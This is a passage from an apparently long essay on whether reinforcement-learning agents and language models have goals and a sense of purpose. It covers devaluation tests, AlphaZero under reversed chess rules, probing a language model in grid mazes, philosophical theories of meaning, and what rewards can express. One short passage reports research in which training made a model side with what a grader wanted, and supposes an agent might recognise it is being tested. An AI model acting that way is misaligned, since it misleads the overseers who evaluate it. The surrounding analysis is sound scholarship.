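| Learned model with minimal planning | about 1,700 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | about 14,900 |
| Q-learning (model-free) | about 39,500 |

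The thorough planner passes because it stores the reward at each exit separately from how to get there. When one reward changes, it can work out a new route from every square. The model-free methods store only how good each action has turned out to be, so they need new experience to carry the change back to earlier actions. But a learned model isn't always enough. MuZero fell short of the planner's ideal performance on a version of the MountainCar task.

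*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes combining devaluation experiments on AI agents with interventions, because an agent could pass a test as simple as devaluation in many ways.

A rat in such a test can adjust both when food moves and when it loses its value. The maze agent represents the cheese as a target and can often adjust when it moves, because its channels track the new position. But the agent apparently can't revalue the cheese without retraining. The network has no input for what the cheese is worth, and no part of it is known to store that worth separately, so if the cheese now carried a penalty, the agent would presumably walk to it as before.

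### Chess in which the checkmated side wins

The rule change imagined earlier, under which a checkmated player wins, would be a devaluation test for AlphaZero. Nobody seems to have tried it, so the argument here is hypothetical. Suppose programmers gave the new rule to AlphaZero's search, with +1 for the checkmated player and −1 for the other, but left the network's weights unchanged.

Near the end of the game, AlphaZero would adapt at once. If White could give checkmate, the network would still give the mating move a high probability, and the search would try it early. But the rules would now return −1 for White, so the search would turn to other moves, and AlphaZero would abandon a move that had always been rewarded, as the rat does when it leaves the lever.

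A few moves earlier, most of the lines it examined would stop before the game was over, and the network would evaluate them by the old rule. Suppose that 20 of the 100 continuations examined after some move reached a finished game worth −1, while the network gave the other 80 its old estimate of +0.95. The search averages these results:

$$\frac{80 \times 0.95 - 20}{100} = 0.56$$

The move would still look good. In the opening, no line would reach checkmate, so AlphaZero would play exactly as before. It would protect its king, win material and chase the opposing king, but would then avoid finishing the game.

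Flipping the sign of the network's value estimate wouldn't fix this. AlphaZero would try to lose its pieces, but an opponent who knew the new rule would avoid giving checkmate unless forced to, and forcing an opponent usually takes strong pieces. For this reason, chess problems called *selfmates*, in which White has to make Black deliver checkmate, often give White a large advantage in material. The network would have to relearn which positions are good, although much of what it had learned about pins, forks and mating threats would still be useful.

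The complete program would therefore pass the test only near the end of the game, and the network alone would fail throughout. The part that passes is the hand-written search, which also raises the philosophical question of whose goal it is. A human grandmaster would probably play the new game badly at first too, making old moves out of habit, but could understand from the first move that a safe king was no longer an end in itself.

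A fairer test would use a network whose training rewarded keeping the goal separate from the means. AlphaZero's training did not, because under a single fixed rule a network can play just as well without that separation. The new network could train on a mix of ordinary and reversed chess, with one extra input indicating which rule applied. Researchers could then look for an internal state that carried the rule, switch it mid-game, and check whether the network's play changed in openings as well as endings.

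## Language-model agents: having the concept of purpose from human text

If someone told a language model that a checkmated player now wins, it might play the new game badly, but it could explain why a safe king had become a disadvantage. AlphaZero has no input through which anyone could tell it about the new rule, and its training contains no discussion of aims.

Unlike a game-playing agent, a language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards good answers or completed tasks. People write constantly about what they and others want. If a woman in a story looks at the station clock, drops her fork and runs, the next words depend on her wanting to catch a train. Training on next-word prediction therefore favours networks that pick up on aims, including aims that the text never mentions. The resulting models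 can describe purposes, attribute them to people and state their own task, so they have at least a working version of the concept of purpose.

### Would a game agent need the concept?

In self-play chess, the opponent always plays to win. Because this aim never varies, representing it wouldn't help the agent predict anything. AlphaZero's search program also has the aim built in, since it rates the opponent's moves higher the worse they are for AlphaZero.

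Poker and Stratego hide information, but all the players still want the same thing. A poker player may wonder whether a large bet is a bluff, which comes close to asking what the bet is for. But an agent can answer this by estimating how often players bet that way with weak cards.

An agent would have more use for the idea of an aim if its opponents wanted different things. Suppose each player in a map game draws a secret card that names the castle they have to capture, either the northern or the southern one. Opponents who want the northern castle step north 80% of the time, and those who want the southern one do so 20% of the time. If both cards are equally likely, then after two steps north the probability that the opponent wants the northern castle is

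$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

An agent wins more often if it defends the castle its opponent wants to attack, so by Nayebi's argument about memory, a strong agent has to keep track of something like which castle that is. It might only be tracking "this opponent tends to go north", though. A wall whose only gap is further south would separate the two possibilities, because an opponent who wants the northern castle would have to go south for a while. If the agent still expects an attack in the north, it is tracking where the opponent is trying to get to.

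That would be a representation of another player's goal, but the concept of purpose covers any aim held by anyone, including the agent itself. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf give an agent some incentive to learn this broader concept. A few players secretly want to eliminate the rest and survive by voting as if they shared the majority's aim, so they benefit from considering which aim the others would infer from their votes. But an agent might instead learn voting habits that work without representing anyone's aims or inferences. One game also contains only a handful of aims, while human writing contains a vast number.

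### A language model in a maze

An agent's ability to talk about aims doesn't show how it pursues them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text grid with symbols for the walls, its own position and a goal square. The model had to reach the goal one move at a time, and it reasoned in writing before it moved.

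The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes without loops. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance. The tic-tac-toe models that Nagar and Tan studied seemed much less consistent, since they often chose different moves on rotated boards. However, similar average performance doesn't show that GPT-OSS-20B chose corresponding moves on the transformed grids.

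The researchers then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Few of its moves were mistakes, but 75% of those took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

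Langosco and colleagues' maze agent also collected keys it couldn't use, but it had learned to value keys by being rewarded for opening chests. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model associated keys with progress because it was trained on text about games. The prompt that set out the task may also have contributed, because it explained what keys and doors do. In either case, the model could state its task correctly but was still drawn towards keys, which played no part in the task.

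### The map and the plan

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activity just before it began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units was right about 70% of the time. It usually labelled the goal square correctly but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it recovered the walls poorly.

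A simple linear probe reached only 39.1% on grids where the larger one reached 75.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. But the linear probe received the coordinates $x$ and $y$ as two extra numbers alongside the activity $g$, so its score for each kind of square $k$ was

$$l_k = w_k^{\top}g + a_k x + b_k y + c_k$$

Scores of this form can only divide a grid into a few regions with straight edges, at most one for each kind of square. A probe that uses these scores would fail to mark scattered walls even if the model's activity contained their exact positions, so its failure is weak evidence about how the model stores the map.

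The researchers also asked whether the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if its own map were accurate. Suppose the goal is in the same row as the agent, further to the right, but the map shows it one row too low. Moving down would then be a mistake on the real grid, though it would bring the agent closer to the goal's position on the map.

| Obstacle density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
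|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (a maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, the decoded map could account for 57.9% of the mistakes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the matches must be luck, because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. In most conditions, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, so the model must have used information that the probe missed. The maps accounted for more of the moves when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but each extra candidate also makes a match more likely.

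Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use earlier predictions to work out later ones. Using activity recorded before the model reasoned, the best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time. Using activity from after reasoning, it got 66.5%. The earlier activity was better for predicting the first five moves together, but the decoder got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get about 0.1%, though a decoder using only the rough direction of the goal would also beat that. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the whole route with a more definite choice of the next step.

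The interventions were much less successful than those in Sokoban or the cheese maze. The researchers copied in activity from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's move only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the grid text or immediately before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer at the probed positions had no effect. Replacing everything the model computes from the grid text is close to giving it a different grid, much as removing the cheese vector resembled hiding the cheese.

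One explanation is that the model spreads the information over many layers. Arghal and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Choi and others in which probes could also read information from single layers, but changing behaviour took broader edits. Another is that the model doesn't need to store the goal's position, since the grid remains in the prompt and the model can consult it again while it reasons. The evidence for an internal goal that steers action is therefore weaker here than for the cheese-maze network, even though that network could not describe its goal.

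A model may miss a goal because it lacks the abilities the task requires or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Arghal and colleagues describe a 2025 measure of goal-directedness by Everitt and others that takes a model's abilities into account. Everitt and others used it to show that goal-directedness differs from performance and carries over between tasks. In the same year, Bellot and others proved that an agent's behaviour reveals its goals only to a limited extent if its internal picture of the world is wrong.

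### The case for learning without human text

If the useless key attracted the model because of what people write about games, it is a small example of a problem that David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, see in training on human data. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that an agent trained to imitate people also inherits their errors. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, for example, might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver imagines a language model in a society that believes the earth is flat, and says the model would keep that belief if it had no contact with the world.

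Human judgement can also limit what an agent learns. If an expert scores an agent's suggestions before anyone tries them, the agent can't learn a strategy the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards based on consequences, such as exam results for a teaching agent or the strength of a new material. They expect agents that learn this way to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and point to the new strategies AlphaZero discovered in chess and Go. They acknowledge that such agents may be harder to interpret.

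AlphaZero supports the claim that experience can produce concepts people lack, although grandmasters could learn some of them. It gives weaker support for doing without human text in the wider world, where nobody can write down the rules or a single definition of winning. The argument about inherited errors also applies mainly to agents that never test what they have read. A text-trained agent can go beyond its text in the same way that AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, went beyond human proofs. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton themselves use as an example, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

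Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, will use no human data at all, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They also say that its system could rediscover language for itself. Both work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company. Silver told WIRED that he plans to put agents in simulations where they learn to achieve goals and collaborate, but gave few details. Sutton has started a separate company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his cofounder hold that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning after it leaves one.

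Ineffable launched in April 2026 without a published research roadmap, according to Doolpa's *AlphaGo Architect David Silver Raises $1.1B for Ineffable Intelligence* (2026), and appears to have published no results by late 2026. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that three of its new cofounders worked on AlphaStar. They will know the plan is hard, since AlphaStar did far worse without human games to learn from.

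A psychological objection is that experience alone doesn't tell a learner what matters. In *The Shape of the Ask*, rustj argues that the world is too complex for any mind to take in whole, so intelligence depends on finding what is significant in it. A poem in the same post, credited to an AI persona, suggests that children learn what matters by noticing what other people reach for, want or fear.

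As a general claim about concepts, this seems too strong. AlphaZero learned which features of a chess position matter from the results of its games, without being told. The objection is stronger for the concept of purpose, which an agent has little reason to form unless it meets others whose aims differ from its own. Silver's simulations could include such agents. If they had to ask each other for help and work out whom to trust, they would face the same problem as the player with the secret castle card, but with many more possible cards. They might form a concept of purpose without human text, though it might not match ours.

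### Understanding an aim and having one

A dog that scratches at the door wants to go out, and it can want this without any idea of what a purpose is. A person can also understand a purpose without having it as their own. For example, a travel agent can understand why a customer is going on a pilgrimage, arrange every stage of the journey around that purpose, and book a stag weekend for the next customer with equal care.

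GPT-OSS-20B may be in a similar position. If the prompt had said that the goal square was now a trap, the model would presumably have tried to avoid it at once, whereas the cheese-maze network would have needed retraining. This flexibility would help the model in a devaluation test, but it also suggests that the aim came from the prompt and that a different prompt would have replaced it as easily.

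The travel agent also has purposes that last from one customer to the next, such as earning a living. Training may leave a language model with lasting tendencies too. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, reinforcement learning made a model more inclined to side with whatever it believed the grader wanted. This tendency is a better candidate for a goal that the model brings to its tasks, but it doesn't show that the goal matters to the model.

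That tendency also depends on the concept of purpose, because an agent has to be able to think about what a grader wants before it can try to provide it. The CoinRun agent couldn't consider why someone had put a coin in the level. An agent that had read about games might guess that collecting the coin was the goal, and go back for it when the researchers moved it. It might equally work out that the researchers were testing it, and collect the coin for that reason.

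## Whether the agent's internal states have meaning and whether its goals are its own

Researchers say that a chess network "represents" a mate threat or that a maze agent "pursues" cheese. Their evidence is that certain internal activity accompanies the threat or the cheese and affects what the agent does. Smoke also accompanies fire and makes people leave a building, but it isn't about fire in the way that a thought can be. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and about when a goal belongs to a system and not just to the people who built it.

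### Meaning from selection

A thought can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. A theory of meaning has to explain why this person's mental state means "cat" and not "cat or blowing paper", even though either can cause it.

*Teleological* theories hold that a state's meaning depends on its function. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, even in a person whose gland can't, because natural selection favoured glands that did. On these theories, a state likewise means whatever it was selected for tracking, even when it occurs in error. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed influential versions of this idea. Dretske applied it to learning, which, like selection, can give a state its function, but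 within a single lifetime.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's account of representation with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The account requires that a state of the bird's visual system accompany red pellets, that the bird learn to peck when it is in that state, and that it learn this partly *because* the state accompanies the pellets. The bird then uses the state as an indicator of pellets, which for Dretske means that the state represents them.

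Suppose a state in a chess network is active when the agent's king is under threat. At first, the weights connecting this state to the rest of the network are random. Threats to the king often lead to losses, so training adjusts the weights until the state lowers the value estimate and makes defensive moves more likely. If training makes these changes because the state accompanies threats, all three conditions hold, and the state means "my king is under threat".

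Probes and interventions can show that the state accompanies threats and affects the moves, but the third condition concerns the network's history. Researchers could test it by repeating the training with altered game results, so that threats to the king no longer made a loss more likely. If the state then never came to influence defensive moves, its connection with threats would help explain why it came to influence them in ordinary training.

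### Meaning inside the game

On a rival view, a game concept gets its meaning from its role in the game. A bottle top can serve as a knight in chess if the players can tell it from the other pieces and move it as the rules allow. The knight doesn't refer to a soldier on a horse, or to anything else outside chess. Likewise, AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, could have states with the full meaning of "group" or "liberty" in Go, but these states would not refer to anything beyond the game.

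The limits of this kind of meaning are clearer in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A person recognises the ball and the wall because they know balls and walls from elsewhere. A network might learn to group the right pixels and use them correctly, but it has never had contact with a real ball. The people who wrote a language model's training text did have that contact, which may indirectly connect the model's words to the world.

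The two views are easier to reconcile for chess than they seem. AlphaZero's training games took place in a computer's memory, so the threats its internal states came to track were situations in a game. Selection can explain which situation a state means, even though the rules of chess determine what that situation is.

Tic-tac-toe and the game of making 15 show why the role matters. If a network receives the moves as letters, its training is the same for both games. That training could not make one of its states mean "two in a line" rather than "two numbers that need a third". It is more natural to say that the state means what the two descriptions share, roughly "one more move wins".

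A stricter view, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that rules exist only within a shared practice, where people can correct each other. On this view, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it takes no part in such a practice. But a program did correct it in a sense, by applying the rules and scoring its training games. Whether this is enough depends on whether correction has to come from other players, who could also disagree about what a rule requires.

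### When a concept misfires

KataGo's mistake about rings of stones is a test case for both views. Suppose the network has a state that normally indicates a safe group, and this state is active for a ring that the opponent is about to capture. If the state means "this group is safe", it misrepresents the ring, but if it means "this group shows many signs of safety", it may be accurate. Rings of this kind hardly ever came up in training, so a state that tracked signs of safety would have earned the same results as one that tracked safety.

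Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and their usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. The frog's state might mean "food" or just "small black dot", since most of the dots its ancestors snapped at were food. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this objection is a leading reason people came to think the whole approach might fail.

Millikan responds by looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains this with a monkey's call to other monkeys. The call's meaning depends on its *consumers*, the monkeys that respond to it, and on the circumstance in which their response would be appropriate. In KataGo, the consumers are the parts of the program that choose moves. When the state is active, they leave the group alone and play elsewhere, which works only if the group is safe. On this account, the state means "safe" and KataGo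 is wrong about the ring.

Theories that focus on what causes the state may give a different answer. The philosopher Bergman suggests accepting that some representations have no fully definite meaning, just as no exact number of hairs marks the point where a person becomes bald. This seems a reasonable description of KataGo before the ring attacks, because safety and its usual signs had rarely occurred separately in its training.

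The role view has its own difficulty with the ring. If a state's meaning is its role in KataGo's own processing, there can't be a mistake, because responding to rings this way is part of that role. The state would mean "safe group or complete ring". The role view can explain the error only if the role comes from the rules of Go, which determine whether the opponent can capture the ring. Something then has to connect KataGo's state to safety under those rules, and the obvious candidate is its training on the results of games. The role view therefore seems to need something like selection to explain such errors.

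### How reinforcement learning might produce goals

Researchers call game-playing systems "agents", but the name isn't much evidence that they have goals. The online essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers already used the word in 1995, well before modern neural networks. Butlin argues that these systems do have goals because of how they learn.

Butlin begins by objecting to Dretske's view that a system is an agent if learning has connected its states to its behaviour in the way described above. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets this standard. It learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, and it presumably has a pattern of activity that accompanies pictures of pandas and leads it to answer "panda". But AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. Like a heart, it has a function but isn't an agent.

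AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the training process supplies the correct answer for each input. AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward but isn't told the best action, and each action affects the situations it faces later. To do well, the agent has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

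Butlin's main example is a program that learned to play Atari games by *Q-learning*. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. When it reaches a new situation $s'$, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to the error

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $a'$ is the best action in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards.

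Suppose an agent can either pick up a crumb worth 1, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a meal worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error. When the agent first eats the meal, the error is 10, so its estimate for eating rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the crumb can never exceed 1, so the agent now prefers the door, although opening it earns no reward itself.

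Butlin argues that an agent is a system that has learned to choose actions because of what they contribute over a whole episode. Its actions then have a standard of success that applies to the whole system, which is what it means for the system to have a goal. A robot programmed to cross a particular maze doesn't qualify, because it hasn't learned. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't qualify either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A trained agent still qualifies after its weights stop changing, because its past learning still explains what it does.

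This is a very undemanding kind of goal. Michie's matchboxes appear to have one, because the result of each game changed the chances of all the moves that led to it. Butlin says that the account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act from a goal instead of a habit.

Butlin's account also makes an agent's goals depend on how it was trained, which can seem strange. AlphaStar outranked most human players after learning only to imitate them, but on this account it had no goals at that stage, because imitation is supervised learning. The Leela network that seemed to look ahead also learned by imitation, so it had no goals either. AlphaZero is harder to classify. Its network also learns from a target for each position, but the targets come from its own searches and games, so the training as a whole depends on where moves lead.

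Butlin accepts that a supervised network could copy an agent's behaviour without being an agent. Good moves would still lead to wins, but the network's own learning would not have depended on whether they did. Yet if the copy had the same weights as the original, every probe and intervention would give the same result for both. Butlin's distinction helps explain where the behaviour came from, but we can't use it to determine whether a network represents winning.

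### Whose goal is it?

A goal can come from outside an agent and still be its own, at least in the sense that the agent's own learning explains how it pursues the goal. The fact that people chose AlphaZero's reward therefore doesn't show that winning is only their goal. Nobody chooses to find food rewarding or pain unpleasant either. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that if human learning also works by maximising reward, then evolution shaped the reward signals in our bodies.

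On Butlin's account, history also determines *which* goal an agent has. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would be failing at its goal, not succeeding at a different one. This is a sensible way to judge its performance, but assuming that its goal is to reach the end of the level predicts its behaviour much better. The word "goal" can mean either the standard that training sets or the outcome that the agent steers towards, and these can differ.

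*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues for the stronger claim that agents which use a model of their environment to search forward can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. Such an agent chooses an action because of what its model predicts will follow. A Q-learning agent opens the door because doing so has acquired a high value, whereas MuZero might choose a move because its search found a good position three moves later.

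*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the possible outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of any agent. The matchboxes would then not be agents, but the Sokoban agent probably would be, because its weights encode part of a world model.

The hand-written search in AlphaZero and MuZero weakens the claim that the agent's reasons for its moves are its own, but doesn't refute it. The search program has no rules about king safety or sacrifices, so the reasons for a particular move depend mostly on what the agent has learned. The preference for winning over losing, however, comes from the designers.

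### The program that wanted its queen out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer complain about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no statement like "I should get my queen out early".

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out too early. In one, the program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move a more valuable one only if it found nothing good enough. If its programmers had designed the scoring for the middle of the game, when aggressive moves are easier to find, few opening moves would score well. The program would then keep turning to the queen too soon, although the programmers had put the queen last to prevent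 early queen moves.

The program's opponents might also be partly why it brings its queen out early. Suppose it uses weak tactics to control the centre, and good opponents respond by attacking its knights. If only the queen can defend them, it will come out early in game after game. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.

Finally, the program might contain an instruction to move the queen if it is early in the game. Cummins argues that even this wouldn't be a belief, because the program executes the instruction without representing it in a form that it could reason from or check against evidence. A rubber band follows the "rule" of stretching when pulled in the same way. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it records them and uses the record to choose its moves.

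Cummins was writing about hand-coded programs, but the distinction also applies to trained networks. The Sokoban agent represents its planned routes, because it builds them while it plays and drops any that turn out to be blocked. It only executes the rule that boxes belong on targets, because that rule is built into its weights.

Cummins's warning also applies to AlphaZero. AlphaZero reliably tries to win, and "it wants to win" predicts its play extremely well. But such a description can be useful even if no internal state corresponds to it, as in Dennett's example of the chess program and its queen.

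### The observer's frame of reference

Dennett was less troubled by this gap than Cummins was. He thought it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us understand it. This raises the question of whether having a goal is a fact about the system or depends on who is describing it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that it depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices that an observer has to make before deciding whether something is an agent. They start from a common definition with four conditions, and argue that each one requires such a choice:

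- *An agent is separate from its surroundings.* But if a person is using a stick, the observer can draw the boundary at the hand or at the end of the stick.
- *It is the source of its own actions.* But whether an observer finds such a source depends on which causes they include in their account of what happened.
- *It has a goal.* But even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
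- *It adapts its behaviour.* But a fixed policy makes different moves in different positions and always the same move in the same position, so it can count as adaptive or not.

The third condition matters most here. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for every outcome can explain any behaviour, because whatever the system does is then optimal. An observer therefore needs a further principle to rule out such explanations before saying that a rock isn't trying to roll downhill. Abel and colleagues describe the choice of principle as arbitrary.

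That seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it has a definite value once we measure it from the platform. Some descriptions of goals also predict more than others. Zero reward is compatible with anything a system might do, so it predicts nothing. If a wall blocks a rock, the rock stops, but the Sokoban agent looks for another way round. Saying that the agent is trying to get the boxes to the targets predicts this, while saying that the rock wants to reach the bottom adds nothing to what gravity and the wall already explain. The researchers mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame, but they have not yet defined frames mathematically.

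Whether AlphaZero has winning as its goal may depend on whether "AlphaZero" includes its search, because it could partly adapt to reversed chess with the search but not without it. Each answer is about a different system that researchers could test, so neither is a matter of opinion.

### What rewards can express

Reinforcement-learning researchers often avoid these difficulties by describing goals as rewards. According to the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the field has come to treat this as a basic assumption, although Sutton offered it as a hypothesis.

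*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be conveyed using only *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through these rewards alone. Her task might be a list of acceptable policies, and she succeeds if every policy on the list earns more reward than every policy off the list.

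One example is the rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Bob can follow it by always going north or by always going east. If both earn the highest possible reward, then north and east must both be best moves from any square where Bob might choose either. A zigzag that mixes the two then earns just as much, although it breaks the rule.

Another example has a very short proof. Suppose a robot packs two bags, one after the other, and has to put an umbrella in exactly one of them. The reward for the first bag is $a$ if the robot packs an umbrella and $a'$ if it doesn't. For the second bag, the rewards are $b$ and $b'$. The two acceptable policies earn $a+b'$ and $a'+b$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $a+b$ and $a'+b'$. Both pairs add up to the same total:

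$$(a+b')+(a'+b) = (a+b)+(a'+b')$$

The two good policies therefore can't both earn more than the two bad ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses. The problem disappears if the robot's situation includes whether it has already packed an umbrella, because the reward for the second bag can then depend on what the robot put in the first.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. The researchers generated random lists of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the lists were impossible to express. Lists of very different policies were especially hard to express.

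Rewards of this kind also can't make random behaviour the only optimal behaviour. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If this is optimal, each move must be a best choice, so always playing rock is optimal too. An opponent who notices a pattern can exploit it, but then the pressure to be unpredictable comes from the opponent and not from the reward alone.

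### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, including gambles between histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
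| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into A and B doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal indifference | An earlier event can scale down the difference between two futures but can't reverse it |

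The first four come from the classical theory of rational choice and guarantee that a single number can measure how good each history is. The fifth makes it possible to build up that number one event at a time:

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The value of a history that begins with event $t$ and continues with $h$ is the reward for $t$ plus the discounted value of $h$, where the discount can depend on $t$. Without the fifth condition, a reward can still express the goal if it can depend on the whole history so far.

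The robot's task breaks the fifth condition because what the robot did with the first bag reverses the preference for the second. It should pack an umbrella in the second bag if it left the first without one, and otherwise leave the second without one.

Other goals violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average cost within £100 a day. Plan A makes 10 deliveries for £100, and plan B makes 14 for £120. The company prefers A because B exceeds the budget. Plan C makes 6 deliveries for £60. If the company tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C, it averages 8 deliveries for £80. If it chooses between B and C in the same way, it averages 10 deliveries for £90. Both mixtures are within budget, so the company prefers the one with B. A single reward can't produce this reversal, however it weighs deliveries against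 cost. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) likewise disputes the claim that one number can adequately represent all the considerations an intelligent agent might have.

Completeness may be the hardest condition for human purposes to meet. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They also mention the view that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared at all. Someone devoted to both may never have decided how much of one they would give up for the other.

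Winning at chess causes none of these problems. There are only three results, everyone agrees on their order, and it makes no difference how a player reached them. The reward hypothesis is therefore most convincing for agents that play board games. But even there, it concerns whether a number can express a goal that someone already has. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards that an agent can work out from its own observations and rewards that a designer supplies based on the designer's own preferences. AlphaZero's training used the second kind, and the theorem doesn't show whether the designer's preferences became the agent's.

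### What a reward of 7 means

A reward of 7 could be excellent or terrible, depending on the other possible rewards. If a chess program were trained with rewards of 9 for a win, 8 for a draw and 7 for a loss, 7 would be the worst possible result. These rewards rank all ways of playing in the same order as AlphaZero's +1, 0 and −1, so the best policy would be the same.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language. They argue that a reward's meaning is the ordering of behaviours it produces. Two sets of rewards that produce the same ordering mean the same thing, just as two sentences can describe the same event.

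The spacing between the rewards matters as well as their order. If a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. If a win is worth 3, a draw 1 and a loss 0, as in many football leagues, the even chance is worth 1.5 on average, which is more than the draw. The order is the same in both systems, but the goals are different because the second makes more risk worth taking.

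Rewards for progress can accidentally change an agent's goal. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to run faster each day. If improving earns a reward but getting slower brings no penalty, the best policy is to repeatedly slow down and then improve again. To leave the original goal unchanged, the penalty for getting slower has to cancel the reward for improving. OpenAI Five's rewards for towers and barracks were not guaranteed to leave the goal of winning unchanged. Maximising them was not quite the same as maximising the chance of winning, so by Abel and Ho's standard they did not mean quite the same thing as "win the game".

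## What a sense of purpose would require beyond a goal

A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours has a goal that a reward could express. Another runner, whose brother died, may want the same finishing time, but her race is part of a larger aim that will continue after it. Psychologists who study purpose are interested in this larger aim.

Kashdan and McKnight (2009), in *Origins of Purpose in Life*, define a purpose as "a central, self-organizing life aim". Each part of the definition adds a requirement:

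- *Central*: the aim is a main theme of the person's identity. If people arranged descriptions of their personality on a dartboard, it would be near the middle.
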